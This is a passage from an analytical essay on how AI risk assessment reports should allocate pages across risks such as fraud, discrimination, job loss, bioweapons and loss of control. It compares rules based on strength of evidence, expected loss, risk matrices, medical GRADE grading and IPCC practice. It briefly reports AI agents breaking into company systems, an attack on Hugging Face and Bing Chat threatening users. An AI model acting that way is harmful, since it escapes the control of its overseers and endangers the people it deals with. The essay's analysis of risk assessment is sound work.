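| Discrimination | Particular AI systems treat some groups worse | 5 | 15 |
| Jobs | Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind | 5 | 15 |
| Fraud | Criminals use AI to trick people out of money | 4 | 12 |
| Biological weapons | AI helps novices solve relevant biology problems | 2 | 6 |
| Loss of control | AI systems escape human control for good | 1 | 3 |

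These numbers depend heavily on which claims the panel chooses to score and how much extra weight it gives stronger evidence. If the panel instead scores loss of control on the claim that AI agents have broken into a company's systems, the score rises to 3 and the section grows to eight pages, the same length as in the 2026 edition. The scores are also arbitrary, because the ladder only puts evidence in order of strength. If each rung counted for twice as much as the one below, lasting loss of control would get about one page.

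### The case for the rule

Governments listen to a panel of scientists because its members can tell a sound study from a poor one, but they have no special authority to say what a society should fear most. A report mostly about well-established harms therefore rests mostly on the panel's skill at judging evidence.

Outsiders can also check evidence of documented harms. Someone who doubts a finding about a hiring system can repeat the test, but nobody can run a similar test on a prediction about AI systems in 2035.

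The rule also gives a panel some protection against being swayed by the most striking story. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee whose warning preceded the UN Panel's event in September 2026, was a junior researcher. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that people have made such claims for years, and criticises the press for showing little interest in where these ones came from. A panel following the rule would have added nothing to its report because of Coxon's resignation, but would have added pages on the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

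### Why estimates of extinction risk are a poor guide

People who want to give catastrophic risks more space than the evidence supports need another reason, and they often cite an estimate of how probable a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of the available estimates.

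A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened before. A forecaster can also use a theory of how the event would come about. That works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

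The rest is personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experienced forecasters' median estimate was 0.38%.

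Track records can't show whom to believe either, because someone who rates one-in-a-million dangers at 1% could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

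Their later work extends the argument from forecasts to policy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that the effects of each policy are also deeply uncertain, including whether it would reduce or increase the risk. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harms, though it accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. In 2026 they reposted the original essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. The preface makes clear that they do not object to forecasting in general.

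This is a convincing argument against dividing a report's pages according to somebody's probability of extinction, but a weaker one for keeping the sections on catastrophic risks short. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why they might underestimate it, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. An assessment report doesn't restrict anyone, so its readers need to know about errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader of the essay similarly asked why the measures shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

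### How medicine grades evidence

Doctors who write treatment guidelines have long had to separate how sure they are of something from how much it matters. Many medical bodies, including the World Health Organization, use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2008.

A guideline panel using GRADE starts by listing the outcomes that could matter to patients, such as death, pain or nausea. It rates the importance of each from 1 to 9, and a rating of 7 or more makes an outcome critical. The panel then grades the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, are imprecise or address a somewhat different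 question, or if unwelcome results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect. Last, the panel decides how strongly to recommend the treatment, considering the quality of the evidence, the treatment's benefits, harms and costs, and what patients value.

A low grade means that the true effect may be very different from the estimate, but people can easily misread it as meaning that the effect is small. For example, the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues would start with a high grade. It would then lose marks for imprecision, because so few novices succeeded, and for indirectness, because completing five laboratory tasks is different from building a weapon. The lower grade would not indicate whether AI-assisted biological attacks are a serious danger.

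Guideline panels can even make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. In 2013, GRADE's developers published guidance listing the situations that justify this. One closely resembles the AI debate, with good evidence of a modest benefit and weak evidence of a catastrophic harm. Their example is testosterone, which improves bone density and muscle strength in men who have too little of it. Weak evidence suggests it could be dangerous for men with or at risk of prostate cancer, so a panel may strongly advise those men against it.

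A panel that allocates pages by strength of evidence confuses confidence in a finding with the finding's importance. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary on AI and nuclear risk, makes a similar distinction. It is sceptical of the more extreme warnings and asks analysts to examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

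The two AI panels can't copy GRADE's last step because they don't recommend policies. They therefore have no obvious place to say that a poorly evidenced risk is important, which may be one reason why people judge a risk's importance by the number of pages it gets. But the panels could copy the first step and rate the importance of each possible harm before anyone reviews the evidence. They could also follow GRADE's practice of keeping a row for every critical outcome in the summary table and, if reviewers find no studies on it, stating that in the row.

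The grades themselves would help less. GRADE works best when several studies have tested the same treatment, and much of the evidence on AI would probably receive a grade of low or very low. A panel would then need finer distinctions, such as those on the ladder, to tell one weakly supported claim from another.

### Where evidence collects

The main objection to the rule is that most evidence concerns harms that are frequent, measurable and already past. A panel that gives those harms the most pages is partly favouring what is easy to study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument about regulation, but most of it also applies to how a report divides its pages. People on both sides of the dispute worked on the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Casper and Kapoor belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

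Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers learned less than they could have. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. A panel's count of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

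Some existing harms are also harder to measure than others. Casper and colleagues give the example of bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, and can test whether they have succeeded, but subtler biases remain in the words and ideas the model associates with different people. Researchers also tend to study the social divisions they know. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, which leaves out much of what matters in India, such as caste. The evidence rule could therefore give too little weight to harms AI systems already cause, as well as to possible catastrophes.

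A record without accidents can also mislead a panel assessing risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without an accident before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

The comparison with tobacco supports the objection less well. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence" against smoking. But the evidence was already strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer. A panel that weighted risks by strength of evidence would have given smoking a long section, so the case mainly shows how an industry can misrepresent evidence. The ozone layer is a better example because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

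Casper and colleagues conclude that missing evidence can be a reason to delay rules on what developers may build, but is a reason to adopt rules that produce information, such as compulsory incident reports. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies", and warn that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports and so misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Both groups thus accept that the existing evidence is a skewed sample, though they disagree about catastrophic risk.

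A panel can know that a sample is skewed without knowing how much to correct for it. Anyone can say that the evidence for their favourite risk is hidden or hard to collect, and a panel that accepted this without further argument would again be favouring whoever told the most compelling story. The panel should ask what evidence the risk would leave if it were real, and whether anyone has been in a position to find it.

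### The evidence dilemma

The problem is worse when a technology changes quickly, which creates the evidence dilemma that both panels describe. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on the risks of delay.

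The evidence rule would build this delay into the report. On the scoring above, a panel writing in February 2026, when the evidence came mostly from laboratories, would have given loss of control fewer than six pages, and then eight after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The delay does limited damage when people can correct the harm afterwards, as they often can with a faulty hiring system, but if the harm is irreversible, the extra pages would come too late to help.

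### The missing ice

In its 2007 climate report, the IPCC left a danger out of its main projection of sea level rise because the evidence was weak. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, assuming that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would keep sliding into the sea at about the rate seen from 1993 to 2003. Some glaciers had recently sped up, but existing models couldn't explain this well, so the IPCC excluded any further rapid change from the range. It stated this exclusion in the table's heading and added in the text that it understood these effects too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound for the rise.

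*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to explain how the consensus on West Antarctic ice loss broke down between the 2001 and 2007 assessments. The 2001 assessment had called a major loss of ice this century very unlikely. New observations contributed to the change, but so did the way the IPCC had chosen its writers and organised their work. For example, the 2001 assessment had a chapter on sea level, while the 2007 assessment spread the subject across several chapters.

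| IPCC assessment | Projected rise by about 2100, all scenarios | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Outside the range; major loss from West Antarctica judged very unlikely |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Outside the range; no likelihood or upper bound given |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm | Partly in the range; a collapse in Antarctica discussed separately |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Partly in the range; a much higher figure given separately, with low confidence |

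The start and end dates differ slightly, so the ranges are only roughly comparable, but between 2001 and 2007 the writers became less sure about the ice while the width of the published range shrank from 79 centimetres to 41. The IPCC attributed the narrower range to better information about some of the other causes of sea-level rise. Many readers missed this explanation. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf wrote in *The IPCC sea level numbers* (2007) that many news articles and blogs had treated the new range as good news. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that policymakers anchor on such figures and may then pay too little attention to what the figures omit.

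In 2013, the IPCC restored the chapter on sea level and included an estimate of faster ice flow in its range for sea level rise. It said that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise substantially above that range this century, probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC added, next to the main range, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and it marked this figure as low confidence.

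The writers in 2007 were right not to invent a number, but they were wrong to publish a range that looked complete when it left out the largest uncertainty. An AI panel would make a similar mistake if its summary gave figures for fraud and lost jobs but mentioned loss of control only in a note on method.

The case is a limited guide to AI. The physics of ice is known, so researchers could improve their models within a few years, but research on loss of control may not progress in the same way. People also remember this case because the concern grew. Panels have presumably left out other weakly supported dangers that came to nothing, and hardly anyone writes papers about those. The 2007 range has not been proved wrong either, since the 2090s are still a long way off.

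### When weak evidence needs more pages

There is also an argument for giving more space to risks with weaker evidence. A panel can cover a well-measured harm briefly by giving the figure, explaining the method and referring readers to the study. A claim that rests on inference needs more space because the panel has to set out each assumption, say what supports it and show where experts disagree. Otherwise, readers can only take the claim on trust or ignore it.

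Meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard also takes up pages. They want forecasts to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough.

The Homeland Security News Wire commentary describes a case in which such reasoning settled the question. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. They had no record of such explosions to consult. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and other physicists could follow the calculation line by line. An argument about loss of control can't be checked to the same standard, because no theory of AI behaviour is as reliable as nuclear physics, but readers can still identify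 which step they doubt.

Giving speculative claims extra pages for explanation means that the most elaborate scenario gets the most room, even though each additional step is another place where it could fail. Some readers may also take the length as a sign of strong evidence. Some gaps in the evidence need only a sentence, such as a statement that nobody has tested whether an AI system can carry out a particular step of an attack.

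Well-documented harms can also need a lot of space. Explaining why AI may or may not have caused the gap in young Americans' employment takes longer than explaining many laboratory results. The length of an honest explanation depends on how complicated the reasoning is, which has no fixed relation to the strength of the evidence.

### What the rule can settle

A panel should match the confidence of each claim to the strength of the evidence. It can state flatly that criminals use cloned voices to steal money, and add that nobody knows how often. It should present lasting loss of control over AI as an inference, name the steps toward it that researchers have demonstrated, and say that no case has occurred. The panel can give both statements equal prominence without suggesting that the evidence for them is equally strong.

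Under the rule, the panel also shouldn't give a page to a claim that has neither evidence nor a stated line of reasoning behind it, because there is nothing to assess. When two harms are similarly important and need similar amounts of explanation, it is reasonable to give more space to the better established one, since readers can do more with the findings.

Beyond this, the strength of the evidence for a risk is a poor guide to how much space it should get. A panel that cuts its section on biological weapons because the trials are inconclusive would be treating uncertainty as a sign of safety. If it keeps the section, it should be able to explain why the harm would matter and what each page helps readers understand.

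## Weighting risks by probability and severity

Strength of evidence tells readers how far to trust a claim, but a minister also needs to know how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The usual way to combine the two is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

*E* = *p* × *L*

The expected loss from a harm is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the harm happens within a given period and *L* is the loss if it does. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000 has an expected loss of £100, the same as losing £100 for certain. An insurer with many such customers would pay out an average of about £100 per customer. Expected loss is a natural rule for ranking risks because it puts frequent small harms and rare large ones on a single scale.

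Multiplying probability by severity gives some weight even to very rare disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), estimates that an asteroid or comet about three kilometres wide hits Earth roughly once every 10 million years. If such an impact killed all eight billion people now alive, the average would be about 800 deaths a year.

Weighting risks by probability and severity is the most literal reading of the Safety Report's purpose, since Bengio and colleagues want institutions to act in proportion to both.

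### Dividing fifty pages by expected loss

Suppose a panel has 50 pages for four risks and divides them in proportion to expected loss. All the numbers are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units. Fraud and discrimination have a probability of 1 because they already happen. The panel thinks widespread job disruption has a 30% chance. It gives loss of control a one-in-a-thousand chance but assumes the harm would be a thousand times that of fraud.

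| Risk | Probability (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss (*E*) | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Discrimination | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Job disruption | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 18.8 |
| Loss of control | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 12.5 |

The resulting report looks reasonable, but its division of pages depends heavily on the probability assigned to loss of control. If one member of the panel puts that probability at 0.1, loss of control gets 48.5 pages and everything else gets a page and a half. If another member puts it at 0.00001, loss of control gets about 0.2 of a page, or a short paragraph.

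The panel could avoid that number with either of two simpler rules, giving every risk the same space or scoring the evidence for each. On a four-point scale, fraud and discrimination might score 4, loss of control 1, and job disruption 2, because widespread disruption is still a forecast.

| Risk | *p* = 0.00001 for loss of control | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.1 | Equal split | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
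| Fraud | 16.6 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Discrimination | 8.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Job disruption | 24.9 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| Loss of control | 0.2 | 12.5 | 48.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

Real experts also disagree widely. Estimates of the probability of extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament included 12% and 0.25%. Extinction isn't the same as loss of control, but using these figures in the example gives loss of control about 49 and 23 pages, respectively. Someone on the safety side could point out that it gets the longest section either way.

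But that conclusion depends on the loss of 10,000, which is as disputable as the probability. If the loss were 1,000, the 0.25% estimate would give loss of control fewer than four pages. Cutting *L* tenfold has the same effect as cutting *p* tenfold. Even people who agree about what would happen may disagree about *L*, because someone who counts only people alive today will give extinction a far smaller loss than someone who also counts future generations. The other losses are also hard to put in the same units, since fraud mostly costs money and discrimination can deprive someone of a job or a fair hearing.

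The length of time an assessment covers can also affect how it divides its pages between fraud and loss of control. Fraud causes losses every year, whereas people could permanently lose control of AI only once. If the yearly probability of losing control is small and constant, covering ten years instead of one multiplies both expected losses by about ten, so the division of pages stays the same. If that probability rises as AI systems improve, covering a longer period increases the share of pages for loss of control.

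### Extreme losses and tiny probabilities

Using severity or probability alone would divide the pages worse than using both. If the panel used only severity, loss of control would get 49.7 of the 50 pages, however unlikely it was. If the panel used only probability, loss of control would get about a fiftieth of a page, or roughly ten words. Nearly every rare disaster would get almost no space under that rule, including ones that a government could cheaply prepare for.

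Multiplying probability by severity is supposed to prevent both results, but it works badly when the loss has no obvious limit. Someone could propose a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of 100 billion units. Its expected loss is 100, more than twice that of the four original risks together. No evidence about AI could distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the scenario's share of the report would depend on how large a loss that person chose to assume.

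A single value of *L* also hides how much the loss could vary. Loss of control might cause a week of disruption or end civilisation. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1%, and each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely. The first loss adds 0.1 to the total expected loss, the next adds 0.01, and the total settles at about 0.11, so the panel can safely ignore the most extreme cases. If each tenfold larger loss is instead only ten times less likely, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail, every step adds another 0.1 and the total keeps growing as the panel adds worse cases.

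In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that losses from global warming may have a heavy tail. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they can't treat extreme warming as negligibly unlikely. In his model, the expected loss of welfare is infinite unless the economist limits how bad a catastrophe can be, and the estimate then depends heavily on that limit. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special assumptions. He objected that the result implies people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, when in practice they don't.

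Nobody has the data to show whether losses from AI have a heavy tail. Weitzman's argument is still a useful warning about the example, where somebody chose to cap the loss at 10,000. A panel that calculates expected losses should state its cap and show how the result changes under different caps.

### What risk matrices hide

Governments often avoid exact figures by placing each risk in one band for likelihood and another for impact, then plotting it on a grid called a risk matrix. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses five bands for each. Its impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including damage to the economy and to essential services. The table shows only the bands for deaths.

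| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The top impact band, which the government labels "catastrophic", has no upper limit. On deaths alone, a disaster that kills 1,500 people and one that kills 15 million both score 5. In some of the AI literature, "catastrophe" means something much larger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. An official who knew the register could take an AI panel's warning of catastrophe to mean something thousands of times smaller than the panel meant.

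In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) examined such grids mathematically and found that they can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller risk higher. Under the UK bands, a 6% chance of 250 deaths scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while a 4% chance of a million deaths scores 3 and 5. The expected deaths are 15 and 40,000, but multiplying the scores gives 16 for the first risk and 15 for the second. The UK government plots the scores without multiplying them, which avoids this particular mistake, though readers may still multiply them.

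Cox also showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. The risks that AI panels cover seem to fit this pattern, since fraud is more likely but less severe than loss of control. A matrix would therefore be a poor way to divide an AI report's pages.

The UK register shows uncertainty in a way worth copying. Assessors rate their confidence in each score, and the government draws the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's dot on the grid. In the 50-page example, the line for loss of control would run from 0.00001 to 0.1, across four of the five likelihood bands. An official would learn more about the state of expert opinion from that line than from a dot in the middle of it.

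### Worst cases and slow-moving risks in the UK register

Each dot in the UK register represents a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The government gives this scenario a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and the highest impact score.

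Assessing a risk by its worst plausible case, and discarding highly unlikely variations, helps people who plan for emergencies. A hospital needs to know how many patients to prepare for, and an average across all possible pandemics is little help. This method wouldn't settle the dispute about AI, because experts disagree about whether permanent loss of control is the worst plausible case or one of the variations that assessors should discard.

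The register also covers only acute risks, meaning separate events that call for an emergency response. Its assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks and five years ahead for others. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks in a different document because it thinks estimates of probability and impact work less well for them.

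For the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, officials reviewed the literature on each risk, used existing scenarios and held workshops to imagine how the risk might develop. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect each other. The analysis lists 26 risks but has no assessment of one, end-to-end encryption, which was still under review.

According to its contents page, each of the other 25 risks gets four or five pages. AI, fraud, climate change and plant pests get four each, while diseases carried by food get five. These similar lengths make it hard to mistake page counts for a ranking. But they don't help a minister choose between climate change and plant pests, and a complicated subject may need more space than a simpler one.

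Treating AI as a chronic risk suits some of its effects, such as gradual changes in employment, but not a sudden loss of control, which would be an acute event by the government's definition. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. His reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), did not commit to adding them. He said that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact score for them.

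The UK government still classed AI as a chronic risk when it published the 2026 register and its guide in July 2026. It now requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks could make it worse, and gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. AI can therefore raise a cyberattack's score, although AI itself is not scored.

### Why RAND did not rank catastrophes by expected loss

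RAND's assessment is closer to the problem facing the AI panels, because it covers AI alongside dangers for which the evidence is very different. A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, which Willis and colleagues carried out for the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA. (Their co-author Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the Arvind Narayanan who argues against relying on extinction estimates.) They assessed pandemics and the five hazards shown below.

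| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or comet | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, less on their global effects |
| Warming of more than 4 °C | Less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
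| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues accept that multiplying probability by consequence is often useful, but they give two reasons for not basing the assessment on it. For several of the hazards, they would have little confidence in any probability estimate, even one from a carefully structured expert survey. The hazards also arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

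They instead asked how each hazard could unfold, what effects it could have, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. The effects they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of basic human capabilities. Their summary chart shows how far each hazard's effects would spread and how good the evidence is, but has no axis for likelihood. They warn that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that the hazard is improbable.

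The assessment was probably right to describe AI hazards step by step instead of estimating their probability. An estimate of one in a thousand for AI would look as solid as the figure for asteroids next to it, even though it would be based on opinion rather than on evidence like craters and telescope observations. The step-by-step descriptions also show officials where they could intervene. But a government still has to divide its money among the hazards, and the assessment leaves the reader to do most of the comparing.

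Willis and colleagues also suggest weighing AI's possible harms against its benefits when deciding how to manage it. A simple *E* = *p* × *L* leaves out the benefits, but people develop AI for them, whereas nobody benefits from an asteroid impact. An AI panel could weigh both too, but should then report the harms and benefits separately. Otherwise a large benefit to one group could cancel out a serious harm to another.

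### Forecasts and scores for AI

Bengio and colleagues have moved some way towards probabilities. For the 2026 edition, they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities and used four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Both the forecasts and the scenarios concern what AI systems will be able to do, so estimating the probability of a particular harm requires further assumptions about how people will use the systems and how well safeguards will work.

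The scenarios could still make disagreements easier to understand. In the 50-page example, two experts might agree that the probability of loss of control is 0.00001 if progress stalls and 0.1 if it accelerates sharply. Their overall estimates would differ only because they expect different rates of progress, and new evidence about progress arrives every few months. A panel that published these conditional estimates would show readers where the experts disagree. It would also need to say how likely it considers each scenario, or that it can't, because readers might otherwise treat the four as equally likely.

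A panel could also ask its members to score every AI risk for probability and severity, but the page allocation would then depend heavily on how the panel combined their scores. Suppose two members put the probability of loss of control at 0.1 and 0.00001. The ordinary average is about 0.05, which gives loss of control 47 of the 50 pages. The geometric average, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large, is 0.001 and gives it 12.5 pages. Because both averages are standard, the panel should publish the individual scores and the reasons for them, along with the exact event and period that members had in mind.

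Other researchers describe the risks without assigning probabilities. Chin maps the steps by which each of six possible AI catastrophes could lead to harm. The six include biological and chemical attacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. He also classifies them along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it affects outsiders. This avoids invented numbers but still requires judgement. For example, Chin classes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as affecting mainly those directly involved, which seems wrong for a released pathogen. Descriptive labels therefore need as much checking as scores, although readers can more easily see what they disagree with.

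*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) focused on severity. It took a scale that NIST, the US standards agency, already used to rate the impact of harmful events, and added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society as a whole. NIST had said it wanted more emphasis on unlikely AI effects with serious consequences, but also that any guidance had to be practical. Such a scale is practical because assessors can record how bad a harm would be without first agreeing on its probability.

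### Irreversible losses and unequal ones

Expected loss treats two harms as equal if *p* × *L* is the same, even if people could repair only one of them. Irreversible harms deserve some extra weight because nobody can correct a mistake about them afterwards. According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes difficulty of reversal among the features that help identify systemic risks.

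Irreversibility is easy to count twice, though. If the panel chose a loss of 10,000 partly because loss of control would be permanent, adding a bonus for irreversibility would inflate the figure. Precaution can be hard to reverse too, as when a government closes a line of research and its researchers leave the field. A panel could avoid both problems by describing reversibility in words next to the severity estimate.

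The formula also leaves out who suffers the loss. A fraud that takes £10 from each of a million people costs the same in total as one that takes £10,000 from each of a thousand, but the second could leave its victims unable to pay their rent. Discrimination often falls on people who are already worse off, so a simple total may understate the harm. FEMA's *National Risk Index* (2025), which ranks American counties by their risk from hazards such as floods and earthquakes, accounts for this by combining expected annual loss with measures of social vulnerability and communities' ability to cope.

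People on the ethics side could use this argument to ask for more pages on discrimination. It also supports giving space to catastrophes, since Barrett and colleagues note that disasters often hit disadvantaged people hardest. They add that many small harms to individuals can build up into a catastrophe. Considering who bears the loss therefore doesn't automatically favour either side, but it is a reason for a panel to name the likely victims in every section.

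### A minimum for each risk, and the rest by usefulness

Even a perfect estimate of expected loss would measure only the size of a problem. A page in a report is useful if it helps someone make a better decision, and officials don't always have the most to learn about the largest problem.

In economics, the value of information is how much someone can expect a decision to improve from learning a fact. Suppose a ministry is considering a safeguard against loss of control that costs 20 units. One group of experts thinks it would prevent an expected loss of 50, and another thinks it would prevent only 1. The ministry finds the groups equally credible, so it expects the safeguard to prevent 25.5 and buys it, for an expected gain of 5.5. If it could first learn which group was right, it would buy the safeguard only if the first group was, gaining 30, and would otherwise gain nothing. Its expected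 gain would then be 15 instead of 5.5, so the information is worth 9.5.

Suppose a measure against fraud costs 2 units and would prevent a loss of either 4 or 6. The ministry should buy it in either case, so learning which figure is right is worth nothing for that decision, even though fraud is certain to happen. A report can rarely settle a question completely, so the value of learning the answer is an upper limit on what the report's pages on that question could be worth.

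A mixed rule can use this idea without requiring exact calculations. The panel first gives each of the four risks six pages, enough to explain what is known and what the risk could lead to. It then divides the remaining 26 pages according to how much a decision officials are likely to face could change if they had more information. The scores below are an invented example.

| Risk | Minimum pages | Score for usefulness | Extra pages | Total |
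|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Discrimination | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Job disruption | 6 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 5 | 10 | 16 |

In this example, officials already know that they must act on fraud and discrimination, and mainly need to learn which measures work. Whether they should pay for large retraining schemes depends on whether AI is reducing young people's employment. Loss of control scores highest because experts disagree widely and the possible responses differ greatly in cost. If the panel thought that officials had more to learn about fraud and swapped the scores for fraud and loss of control, fraud would get 16 pages and loss of control would get 10.

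The rule limits how much one disputed probability can affect the allocation of pages. Loss of control must get between six and 32 pages, whereas its share of the space under expected loss ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. The rule also takes account of disagreement among experts. An expert convinced that the probability is 0.1 and another convinced that it is 0.00001 may each think that no further information would change the right decision. A minister choosing between their advice would still benefit from learning why they disagree.

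Allocating pages by risk score, with a minimum for each risk, has several weaknesses. The scores are judgements, and they may differ between a country that builds advanced AI and one that only imports it. The minimum also takes up more pages as the list grows. The 13 risks in the 2025 Safety Report would need 78 pages at six each, so a panel with 50 pages would have to accept a minimum of two or three. People could also split their favourite risk in two to claim the minimum twice, so the panel has to settle its list of risks first.

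The rule also gives little extra space to a serious risk when the right decision about it is already clear. This is a reasonable way to divide pages, but readers might conclude that the risk is minor, so the panel needs to state separately how severe it thinks each harm would be.

Before an AI panel divides its pages, it could ask a few ministries which decisions about AI they expect to make in the next year and what they would need to know to make them. This would help it avoid a mistake FEMA made. *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that FEMA's index doesn't help emergency managers apply the information it gives them, and that FEMA doesn't collect feedback on whether they find it useful.

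## When the same cautious wording is used for every risk

Once a panel has divided its pages, it still has to tell readers how unsure it is about each risk. A summary may have room for only a few words on this, which makes it tempting to cover several risks in one sentence with a single qualification. This is uniform hedging, and it may also be a form of false balance if the evidence for the risks is unequal.

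In the highlights of the 2024 interim Safety Report, Bengio names four risks that could emerge as AI improves: large-scale effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. He says of all four that their likelihood "is debated among researchers". This is accurate, but you could say the same of almost any future event, and an official can't learn from it what the researchers disagree about.

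### What "debated" leaves out

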